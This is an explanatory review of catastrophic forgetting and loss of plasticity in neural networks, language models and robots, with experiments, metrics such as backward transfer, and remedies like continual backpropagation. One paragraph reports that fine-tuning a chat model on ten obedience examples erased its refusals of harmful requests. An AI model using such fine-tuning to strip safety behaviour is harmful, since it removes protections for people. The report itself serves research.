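# Catastrophic forgetting and continual learning in deployed robots and language models

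## What continual learning is and how forgetting is counted

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier skills or knowledge when a neural network trains on something new. Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, means learning from a sequence of tasks, or from data that change over time, while keeping what was learned before. People do this fairly well, but neural networks, which underlie current language models and many robots, mostly do not. This is one reason developers usually stop a model's learning before they release it. Forgetting is a problem for a household robot that must learn a new chore and still do the old ones, or a chatbot that must take in this month's facts without getting worse at arithmetic. It also affects whether a machine could form a behavioural character from its own experience, meaning dispositions that differ between individuals and stay consistent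 across situations and over time.

### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in these calculations are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. In a gradient step, the training program calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, η is a small number called the learning rate, and ∇L, the gradient, is the list of slopes for all the weights.

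Each training step uses only a few examples. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe how, over many small steps on mixed examples, some of the changes cancel, others add up, and the weights move toward values that suit the whole collection. Mixing is essential because it makes each small batch a fair sample of the collection, so the batch's gradient points, on average, in the same direction as the gradient for the full set. This assumes that the examples are "iid", meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, point out that this assumption fails when data arrive task by task. Each batch then represents only the current task, and the loss does not measure performance on earlier ones.

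Their experiments used 20 tasks made from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by rotating the images through a different angle for each task. A small network trained on all the tasks shuffled together averaged 83% accuracy after one pass through the data and 89% after five. When the same network learned the tasks in order, it averaged 53% with one pass per task, and increasing this to five passes lowered the average to 43%.

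### The 1989 experiment

Researchers had long expected some such interference, but they thought it would be mild. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, trace this expectation to a 1986 conjecture by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the effects of a new task's many small weight changes on old tasks would mostly cancel out. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that this conjecture was wrong.

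In one experiment, a network was trained on the 17 "ones" addition facts, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it got them all right. It was then trained on the 17 "twos" facts alone. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five rounds of practice on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network could not answer any of the ones problems.

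A second experiment compared the network with people. In a 1959 study, volunteers had learned a list of paired items and then a new list that gave the same cues different partners. For example, "locomotive" might be paired first with "dishtowel" and later with "banana". When the volunteers had learned the new list as well as they were going to, they could still recall more than half of the old one. According to McClelland and colleagues, the network had forgotten almost all of the old list before it got anything right on the new one. The word "catastrophic" comes from this contrast with gradual human forgetting.

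Van de Ven and colleagues stress that the same network can learn both tasks if examples of the two alternate during training. The network is therefore large enough, and some set of weights works for both tasks. Sequential training fails to find those weights, or moves away from them.

### Stability, plasticity and two memory systems

Stability is the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity is the ability to acquire new ones. The stability-plasticity dilemma is that measures to improve one tend to damage the other. A network with frozen weights forgets nothing and learns nothing. Large weight changes for every new example give fast learning and fast forgetting. French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of a difficulty that any memory faces, natural or artificial. (Long training can also wear down the ability to learn new tasks at all. This is loss of plasticity, a separate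 fault from forgetting.)

Mammals may avoid the dilemma by having two memories. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores individual events quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many events have in common. In their theory, the hippocampus then reactivates its recent memories, and each reactivation changes the neocortex a little. Part of the evidence comes from HM, a patient with amnesia. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal region on both sides of his brain, he could not remember new events or events from the weeks and months before the surgery, though his older memories seemed intact. This is roughly what one would expect if memories start out in one place and slowly become established in another.

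The theory also rests on simulations. McClelland and colleagues took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but not fly. Training on the penguin facts alone was quick, but it interfered strongly with what the network had already learned. Mixing them with the older facts took longer but interfered far less.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, explain why an animal would also need the fast system. An animal that meets a lion at a watering hole should learn to avoid the place after that one encounter. But storing the event directly in the slow system, with large weight changes, could corrupt its knowledge of harmless animals. They cite an experiment in mice in which blocking the output of part of the hippocampus after learning impaired the later strengthening of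 the memory. They also revise one point of the original theory, arguing that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already holds.

Brains may not be fully immune to catastrophic forgetting either. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them rapidly. French says one reasonable interpretation is that learning the 8-second interval completely overwrote the 40-second one, and the pattern closely resembles what a simple network would do.

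### From pretraining to release

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists three stages in the training of current language models: pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further. Its most common form is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers or, in a robot, example actions. Alignment adjusts the model toward what people prefer, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each answer or action in a situation, and training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the current model produced.

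Developers increasingly train robots in a similar way. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy, usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers typically train it on recordings of robots at work, many made by people steering the robot by hand or remotely, and then fine-tune it for a particular robot or job.

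After that the weights normally stay fixed. A released chatbot can use something said ten minutes ago because the earlier conversation is part of its input, but the conversation does not change the network. Van de Ven and colleagues note that when enough new data have accumulated, companies tend to retrain from scratch on all the data, old and new, despite the cost. Forgetting is one reason for this caution, and lost certification is another. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the second as the main drawback of learning after release, because benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights. After any update, they describe a model that is no longer in use.

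Work on updating such models often uses LoRA and KL divergence. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q, by summing P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)] over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping P and Q usually changes it. For example, if one model answers yes 50% of the time and another does so 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51 from the first to the second and 0.37 from the second to the first.

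### Three kinds of sequence

How badly a network forgets depends a good deal on what it has to do in the test. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three scenarios in *Three types of incremental learning*.

- In task-incremental learning, the learner always knows which task it faces. Someone who takes up the piano and then the violin is never in doubt about which instrument to play.
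- In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same while the circumstances change, as when a driver who learned in sunshine has to cope with snow.
- In class-incremental learning, the number of categories grows and the learner must tell all of them apart. A system that studied cats and dogs, and later cows and horses, must be able to tell a cat from a cow, although it never saw the two in the same lesson.

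To compare the scenarios, MNIST is split into five episodes of two digits each, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, into ten episodes of ten categories each. The table gives final accuracy for plain sequential training and for joint training on all tasks at once, which is the usual standard of comparison.

| Scenario | Question in the digit test | Digits, sequential | Digits, joint | Photos, sequential | Photos, joint |
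|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of this known pair? | 84.3% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 78.8% |
| Domain-incremental | First or second of its pair? (pair unknown) | 60.1% | 98.6% | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Class-incremental | Which of all ten digits? | 19.9% | 98.2% | 7.7% | 49.8% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first two digit tests, so the 60% in the domain-incremental row is only 10 points above chance. The 19.9% is about what a network would score if it recognised only the latest two digits. Task-incremental learning is easier in one sense, because using a separate network for each task prevents forgetting altogether. The difficulty is to do better than separate networks by using what is learned on one task to improve performance on others.

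Deployed systems rarely fit just one row of the table. An instruction such as "fold the towel" identifies the robot's task, but no one tells the robot when the lighting or the towel material changes. Changes can also be gradual, with no boundary between tasks, a setting researchers call task-free.

### Counting what was lost

The standard bookkeeping comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. After each stage of training, the experimenter tests the network on every task, including those still to come, and enters the results in a performance matrix. The entry R(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i. With T tasks in all, and b(i) for the score of an untrained network on task i, three summary numbers follow:

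Final average = (1/T) × the sum of R(T,i) for i = 1 to T

Backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) × the sum of [R(T,i) − R(i,i)] for i = 1 to T−1

Forward transfer = (1/(T−1)) × the sum of [R(i−1,i) − b(i)] for i = 2 to T

Backward transfer is the average change in performance on earlier tasks after the network trains on later ones, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is how much earlier training improves performance on a task before the network trains on it. In an invented example with three tasks, an untrained network scores 10 on each.

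| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 15 | 12 |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 88 | 20 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 80 | 92 |

The final average is (60 + 80 + 92)/3, or 77.3. Task 1 has dropped by 30 points since the network learned it and task 2 by 8, so backward transfer is (−30 − 8)/2 = −19. Forward transfer is (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5.

Average accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model forgot an old task or failed to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues, in their 2024 chapter, describe two hypothetical models, one that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one, and another with the reverse scores. Both average 50%. Backward transfer alone can also hide poor accuracy. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each rotated-digit task its own small network, backward transfer was necessarily zero, but average accuracy after five passes was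 only 67%, against 89% for the shuffled network.

Published figures also need care because papers can use the same name for different calculations. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which reverses the subtraction, so the example above would score +19 and a lower number would be better. The paper's "average forgetting" subtracts a task's final score from its best score before the final stage. If task 1 had risen to 95 after the second stage, average forgetting would be 21.5, but backward transfer would still be −19. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on malware detection, averages the losses over every later stage instead of using only the last, which gives −19.3.

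Definitions of forward transfer vary more. *FreeMOCA* averages all the scores on tasks not yet trained without subtracting a baseline, so the example's forward transfer becomes 15.7 instead of 7.5. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the score just after training on a task with the score of a separate model trained only on that task. If the separate models scored 85 and 90 on tasks 2 and 3, forward transfer would be 2.5.

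All of these measures treat a wrong answer as lost knowledge, but sometimes the network still has the knowledge. French describes an older measure called "savings", which goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century work on human memory and counts how much training a network needs to recover what it lost. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly. Later work found cases where more of the knowledge had actually been lost.

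## Why training on new data damages old skills

A network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so a change that improves one answer usually alters others. For a small change, whether another answer gets better or worse depends on the directions of the two answers' loss gradients.

### One gradient step

Let g_new and g_old be the gradients of the new task's loss and the old task's loss at the current weights θ. Over a short distance, a smooth function changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved, so one training step on the new task, at learning rate η, changes the old loss by

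L_old(θ − η·g_new) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the step lowers the old loss as well as the new one, and if it is negative, the old loss rises. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls the first case transfer and the second interference. If a small step on one example raises the loss on another, a small step on the second would also raise the loss on the first.

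When two tasks share no weights, their gradients have a dot product of zero, so training on one can neither harm nor help the other. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) describes a training rule that uses only the sign of this dot product to decide when an old task needs protection. On image tasks that each used separate rows of the output layer, the dot product was zero and the rule changed nothing. On a sequence of text datasets, where tasks shared weights, the rule modestly outperformed plain fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the training steps that changed a network's outputs most, measured by KL divergence, also tended to align more closely with the direction that raises the loss on the old task.

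The first-order rule has a gap. A network that has just finished learning a task sits near a minimum of that task's loss, where g_old is close to zero, and the rule then predicts no forgetting at all. The next term in the expansion fills the gap. If Δ is the total change in the weights, then

change in L_old ≈ g_old · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues drop the first term and show that forgetting is then at most ½ λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction and ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights moved. *PLATE* (2026) uses the same argument for fine-tuning well-trained models. Forgetting should therefore be mild if the old minimum is flat or if the new task doesn't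 move the weights far.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on two tasks made by shuffling the pixels of handwritten digits. They trained a network on each task with or without settings that favour wide minima. Forgetting of the first task was 1.6 on their measure when both tasks had these settings, 4.8 when only the first did, 12.5 when only the second did, and 19.4 when neither did. The shape of the minimum the network reached on the old task mattered more than how it learned the new one.

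### A network with two weights

A very small network illustrates both terms. It predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A has one example, with input (1,1) and target 2, and the weights (1,1) solve it. Task B has one example, with input (1,0) and target 0. The table shows the network as it trains on B alone with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Weights | Prediction for A (target 2) | Prediction for B (target 0) |
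|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), after training on A | 2 | 1 |
| (0.9, 1), after one step on B | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.81, 1), after two steps on B | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| (0, 1), at the end of training on B | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2), never reached | 2 | 0 |

At the start, A's error is zero, so its gradient is zero, and B's gradient is (1,0). The first step raises A's loss by 0.005, all of it from the second-order term. A's gradient is now (−0.1, −0.1), and B's is (0.9, 0). Their dot product is −0.09, and every later step on B raises A's loss further. Training stops with the weights at (0,1), where B is solved and A's prediction is 1 instead of 2.

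Only the weights (0,2) solve both tasks, so the network has enough capacity for both, yet it forgets A when trained on B alone. Moving from (1,1) to (0,2) lowers one weight as much as it raises the other, so A's prediction would stay at 2 throughout. Training on B cannot produce this change because B's second input is zero, which makes the gradient for w2 zero. A smaller learning rate would only slow the network's move to (0,1). Mixing in examples of A would lead the network to (0,2).

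### Where the damage sits in a language model

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced a large part of forgetting in language models to the output embeddings, a matrix at the end of the model with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores a token by multiplying its row by an internal summary of the text so far, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Han and colleagues trained six models of up to 1.4 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest typical gradients, which belong mainly to tokens rare in the Korean text, removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of the six models, and those models learned Korean just as well. Freezing weights with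 equally small gradients elsewhere removed less than 3%. The body of the network (the layers between the input and output embeddings) has far fewer such weights, so they also tried freezing as many body weights as output weights, which removed between 0.4% and 12%. The sixth and smallest model collapsed at its usual learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

The cause is a combination of two ordinary parts of training. At every position in the text, the gradient raises the score of the correct token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. An English token that never appears in the Korean data therefore gets only downward pushes. Each is tiny, and under plain gradient descent they would hardly matter. But developers usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight:

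step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, √v is their typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. When a gradient is tiny but always points the same way, m and √v are about equal, so the weight moves nearly as far as one with a large gradient.

Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, which cuts the typical step there to less than a thousandth of its normal size. They tried this on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In the seven that trained stably, the change reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9%, and in most runs it didn't measurably impair learning Korean. The eighth model, with 410 million weights, kept little of its old ability in two of six repeated runs and also learned less in those runs.

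The rows of absent tokens drift largely in one shared direction, but subtracting that drift from the finished model reversed less than 5% of the forgetting at best. Subtracting all of it reduced the model's gains on the new text by 8% to 134%. Han and colleagues' explanation is that the remaining changes in the same rows partly compensate for the drift during training, and subtracting the drift afterwards disrupts that compensation. When they removed the remaining changes instead, forgetting grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

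How far this applies to other training depends on the new data. With English instructions in place of Korean text, the old vocabulary stayed in use, and the change to ε removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Even with Korean text, the output embeddings explain only part of the forgetting. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, freezing the body weights with larger gradients removed 44% of the forgetting, more than freezing the output rows did, but it also reduced new learning by 24%. Body weights serve both old and new material, as w1 does in the small example. The output rows of absent tokens are unusual because moving them does almost nothing for the new task, so freezing them barely reduces new learning.

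### Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that is hidden

Tests of savings showed that a network may still hold knowledge even when it answers wrongly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model still held the original facts, they retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the test answers, so the model could answer correctly only if its weights still held them. Accuracy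 on the test returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of training on the new people.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They say the model lost task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular kind of question, and they found that the gradients of the two tasks pointed in opposite directions at the start of the new training. The first-order rule therefore also applies here, but the new training mostly damaged the model's access to the facts. The remaining 4% was a real loss, or at least one that this test could not reverse.

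Trained behaviour can also be lost and quickly recovered. Training Llama 2 7B, a chat model, on ten examples that encouraged total obedience took it from refusing all the harmful requests in a test to refusing none. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. In experiments, robot policies have also recovered quickly.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, using a separate list of possible answers for each group, so that a city used for one group never appeared for the other. They then trained it on facts about new people, using only the second group's list. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then began to decline slowly.

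In Palit and colleagues' account, the early steps push the model's internal representations of all facts in the same direction, toward the second list. This hides the answers from the first list but preserves the differences between facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes, and further training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. When they subtracted the shared shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

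OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text, only partly behaved this way. Its old facts came back after it learned random facts about invented people, but not after it learned which companies make certain real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type hints at its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. In both cases, they restored most of the old facts by removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix in the model's main layers. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

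This seems to conflict with the failed repairs to the output embeddings, but the Korean study edited only the output rows and measured loss on general text, while Palit and colleagues edited the layers before them and measured recall of specific facts. Their edit also reduced recall of the new facts somewhat. A repair that works for one kind of forgetting may well fail for another. The results of prevention vary too. Freezing the bottom layers raised old-task accuracy from 11% to 44% in Zheng and colleagues' question-answering tests, but it made forgetting slightly worse when Han and colleagues tried it with Korean text.

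Ordinary benchmark results are weaker evidence that hidden knowledge is common. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found that most of the losses after fine-tuning were in tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a worked solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests fell less. That would make sense if the models still had the knowledge but had trouble producing it in the right form, though the two sets of tests also cover different skills.

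### Model size and the length of pretraining

Studies disagree about whether larger models forget less. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights kept its ability to translate other language pairs far better than one with half a billion. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises a study by Yun Luo and colleagues as showing that larger models forget more, while *RL's Razor* cites Luo and colleagues as evidence that they forget less. The tests in *RL's Razor*, on models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, found the same trade-off between new learning and old skills at every size. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) compared seven models from 4 to 80 billion weights and found that size had no consistent effect.

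The effect of model size on forgetting is hard to isolate because size rarely changes alone. Larger models may have had less training per weight, and they may also learn less from a small new dataset. Han and colleagues' largest models seemed to forget very little after training on 40 million tokens of Korean. But when training continued to 160 million tokens, the increase in loss on old data grew from 0.24 to 0.31 in a 6.9-billion-weight model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in a 12-billion-weight model.

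Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, controlled for this better than most. They pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned each until it reached the same loss on the new text. The larger models forgot less. They attribute this to spare capacity, based on an estimate that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight. When training included a penalty for changing old outputs, a model of 6 million weights could improve its Spanish without losing English if it had been pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, but not if it had been pretrained on 17,000. So forgetting doesn't require a shortage of capacity, as the two-weight network shows, but a shortage can make it unavoidable. This matters in practice because developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

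Forgetting may also depend on how much a network's internal features change during training. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) found that widening an image network reduced forgetting only if the extra width also made these features change less. Under a different rule for scaling the weights and learning rate, the features kept changing and the extra width did not reduce forgetting. This could explain why earlier studies of image networks disagreed, but Graldi and colleagues did not test language models.

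Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion version before fine-tuning, but about 2% worse on several standard tests afterwards. They did not see this in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

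They also added random noise to the weights of much smaller models, and the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Noise contains nothing for the model to store, so this damage can't come from making room for new information, although a network that already stores more may also be easier to damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to curvature. Developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which leaves the model in a sharper minimum. This makes λ larger in the second-order formula, so the same movement in the weights causes more forgetting.

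### Learning rate

High learning rates cause more forgetting than the first-order rule predicts. Under that rule, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would leave forgetting unchanged. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each and found that, at equal loss on the new data, training at higher rates had reduced general ability more. Their measurements suggest that the model's internal features move roughly in proportion to the size of a step, while the benefit to the new task grows more slowly, so larger steps cause more disruption for the same improvement.

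Marek and colleagues found the same when they compared models at equal Spanish loss, but below a certain learning rate, lowering it further only added training steps without reducing forgetting further. They also found that a high rate in pretraining reduced later forgetting. This fits earlier advice from Mirzadeh and colleagues to start with a high rate and lower it from task to task. They argued that a high rate helps the network find a wide minimum on the first task but moves the weights further away on the next.

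What a low rate costs in new learning seems to depend on the task. When Joshi and colleagues taught a 7-billion-weight model to use software tools, a lower rate and smaller batches gave up one percentage point on the new task and kept nine more on the old ones. Questions from the US bar exam were harder. The model gained 23 points on them if it could lose 10 on its old skills, but only 7 if the limit was 2. A 14-billion-weight model gave the same overall picture. (Researchers also dispute whether a well-chosen rate can match the benefits of training on the model's own outputs.)

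A low learning rate may make new facts especially hard to learn. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-weight model trained on profiles of invented authors. At the usual learning rate, its accuracy on questions about these authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, while its average score on four general tests fell by 9.6 points. With a small fixed rate, the average fell by 1.5 points, but accuracy reached only 65.8%.

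They avoided much of this by varying the learning rate during training. They prove that the forgetting in one small step is at most a constant times the learning rate times the square root of the current loss on the new data. The risk is therefore greatest at the beginning, when the new material is least familiar. Setting the learning rate in inverse proportion to that square root gave 83.3% accuracy and no average drop on the general tests. In Llama 3 8B, the same schedule led to a drop of 1.2 points, compared with 9 for ordinary fine-tuning.

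## Why networks can lose the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. It matters even when forgetting old tasks is acceptable. Experimenters test for it by checking whether the network learns a late task as well as it learned the early ones, or as well as a new network would, without retesting it on the old tasks.

### Three demonstrations

The main evidence comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They made a long sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task the network had to tell apart two of 1,000 categories, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 small images for 250 passes and was then tested on 200 others. Later pairs were no harder on average than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse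 at learning.

With ordinary training, networks scored up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%. The highest learning rate plotted gave the best results on the first two tasks, but performance then fell below the linear network's. At lower rates, performance rose for a while before it declined.

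Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-100 categories and added five more at each stage until it had all 100. The network kept training on the old categories too, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. Since more categories make the problem harder, they compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same images. The earlier training helped up to 40 categories, then increasingly hurt performance. At 100 categories, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

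They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million time steps. The robot walked well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, too early to see the collapse. In the constant-friction case, the robot both forgot a good way of walking and became unable to relearn one.

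The Adam optimizer caused part of the robot's decline. With the usual settings, its average of recent gradients (m) changes much faster than its estimate of their typical size (√v), so a sudden large gradient causes a very large step before √v has adjusted. Making the two change at the same rate reduced the decline, but the robot's performance still worsened after repeated changes in friction.

### What changes inside the network

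The training algorithm is the same for the first task and the 2,000th. Only the starting weights differ, because the network begins with small random weights and then carries its trained weights from each task to the next. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany the decline in the network's ability to learn.

Some units stop responding. A common type of unit, called a ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If the total is negative for every example, the output is always zero. The gradient for the unit's incoming weights is then zero too, so training on those examples cannot revive it. Researchers call such a unit dead, and they call a nearly inactive one dormant. In a sequence of 800 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, up to 25% of the units died under plain gradient descent and up to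 about 60% under Adam.

The weights also grow, and the loss can then curve far more sharply in some directions than in others. A learning rate low enough for the sharply curved directions is too low for the flatter ones. *SingularClip* (2026) describes another effect in networks whose normalisation layers cancel out the overall size of the weights. In these networks, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so learning slows as the weights grow.

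Finally, the units become more alike, so the network's representations use fewer dimensions. One measure of this is the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(k) log p(k))

Here p(k) is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly a layer's outputs extend in one independent direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and most of the layer is redundant. That may be fine for the current task, but it is a poor starting point for learning a different one.

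These three changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made it worse, even though all three measures were about the same as with ordinary training. *AltNet* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper, describes the precise cause as unknown.

### Replacing the least useful units

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate a network's gradients. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a slow turnover of units to it. After each gradient step, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

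1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates the unit's usefulness score, u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A low score means that the unit is barely active or that the next layer makes little use of it.
2. It counts the mature units, meaning those older than a set number of updates, multiplies the count by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
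3. When the total passes 1, it takes the mature unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, score and age to zero. It then subtracts 1 from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it does not affect the network's answers at first. Its score is also zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would soon replace it. In the CIFAR-100 experiment the replacement rate was 0.00001, or about one replacement every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

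Two older methods act on all the weights instead. L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Shrink-and-perturb does the same and adds a little random noise.

| Problem | Weight decay | Shrink-and-perturb | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pairs | Kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks | Also did well | Best of the three |
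| Growing CIFAR-100 | Clear loss of plasticity | Smaller loss | No loss |
| Shuffled digits | Reduced loss | Almost no loss | No loss |
| Robot with changing friction | Largely kept plasticity | No marked gain over weight decay | Little or no loss, with mild weight decay added |

Only strong weight decay kept the robot's performance from deteriorating, and it made the weights so small that the robot was stuck with a mediocre way of walking. With continual backpropagation, a tenth as much weight decay was enough. Resetting the whole network before each task would also restore plasticity, but it would discard what the network has learned. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a fully reset network needed about 125 passes through the images to reach its best accuracy, while a network trained with continual backpropagation needed 10.

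Other researchers have found similar benefits. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), pulling weights towards their starting values rather than towards zero worked about as well as continual backpropagation on image tasks. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) ran simulated walking robots on slippery ground for 400 million steps. The share of dormant units rose steadily with Adam alone but stayed nearly flat with continual backpropagation and with the paper's own resetting method.

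The benefit of continual backpropagation seems to depend on a long sequence of tasks. Dohare and colleagues expected little gain from the method in ordinary fine-tuning, which involves few tasks. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) split CIFAR-100 into only ten tasks and stored 200 images per category for replay, which mixes old examples into new training. Continual backpropagation scored 70.5%, slightly below the 71.6% for replay alone.

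### Evidence from language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding weights on eight languages in turn. They used 5 billion tokens per language and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded it.

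Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, although the effect was fairly small and larger models held out longer. The 5-million-weight model got worse straight after the first cycle, and the 83-million-weight model only after the seventh. Before that, training on other languages had helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. The turning point roughly followed a power law:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

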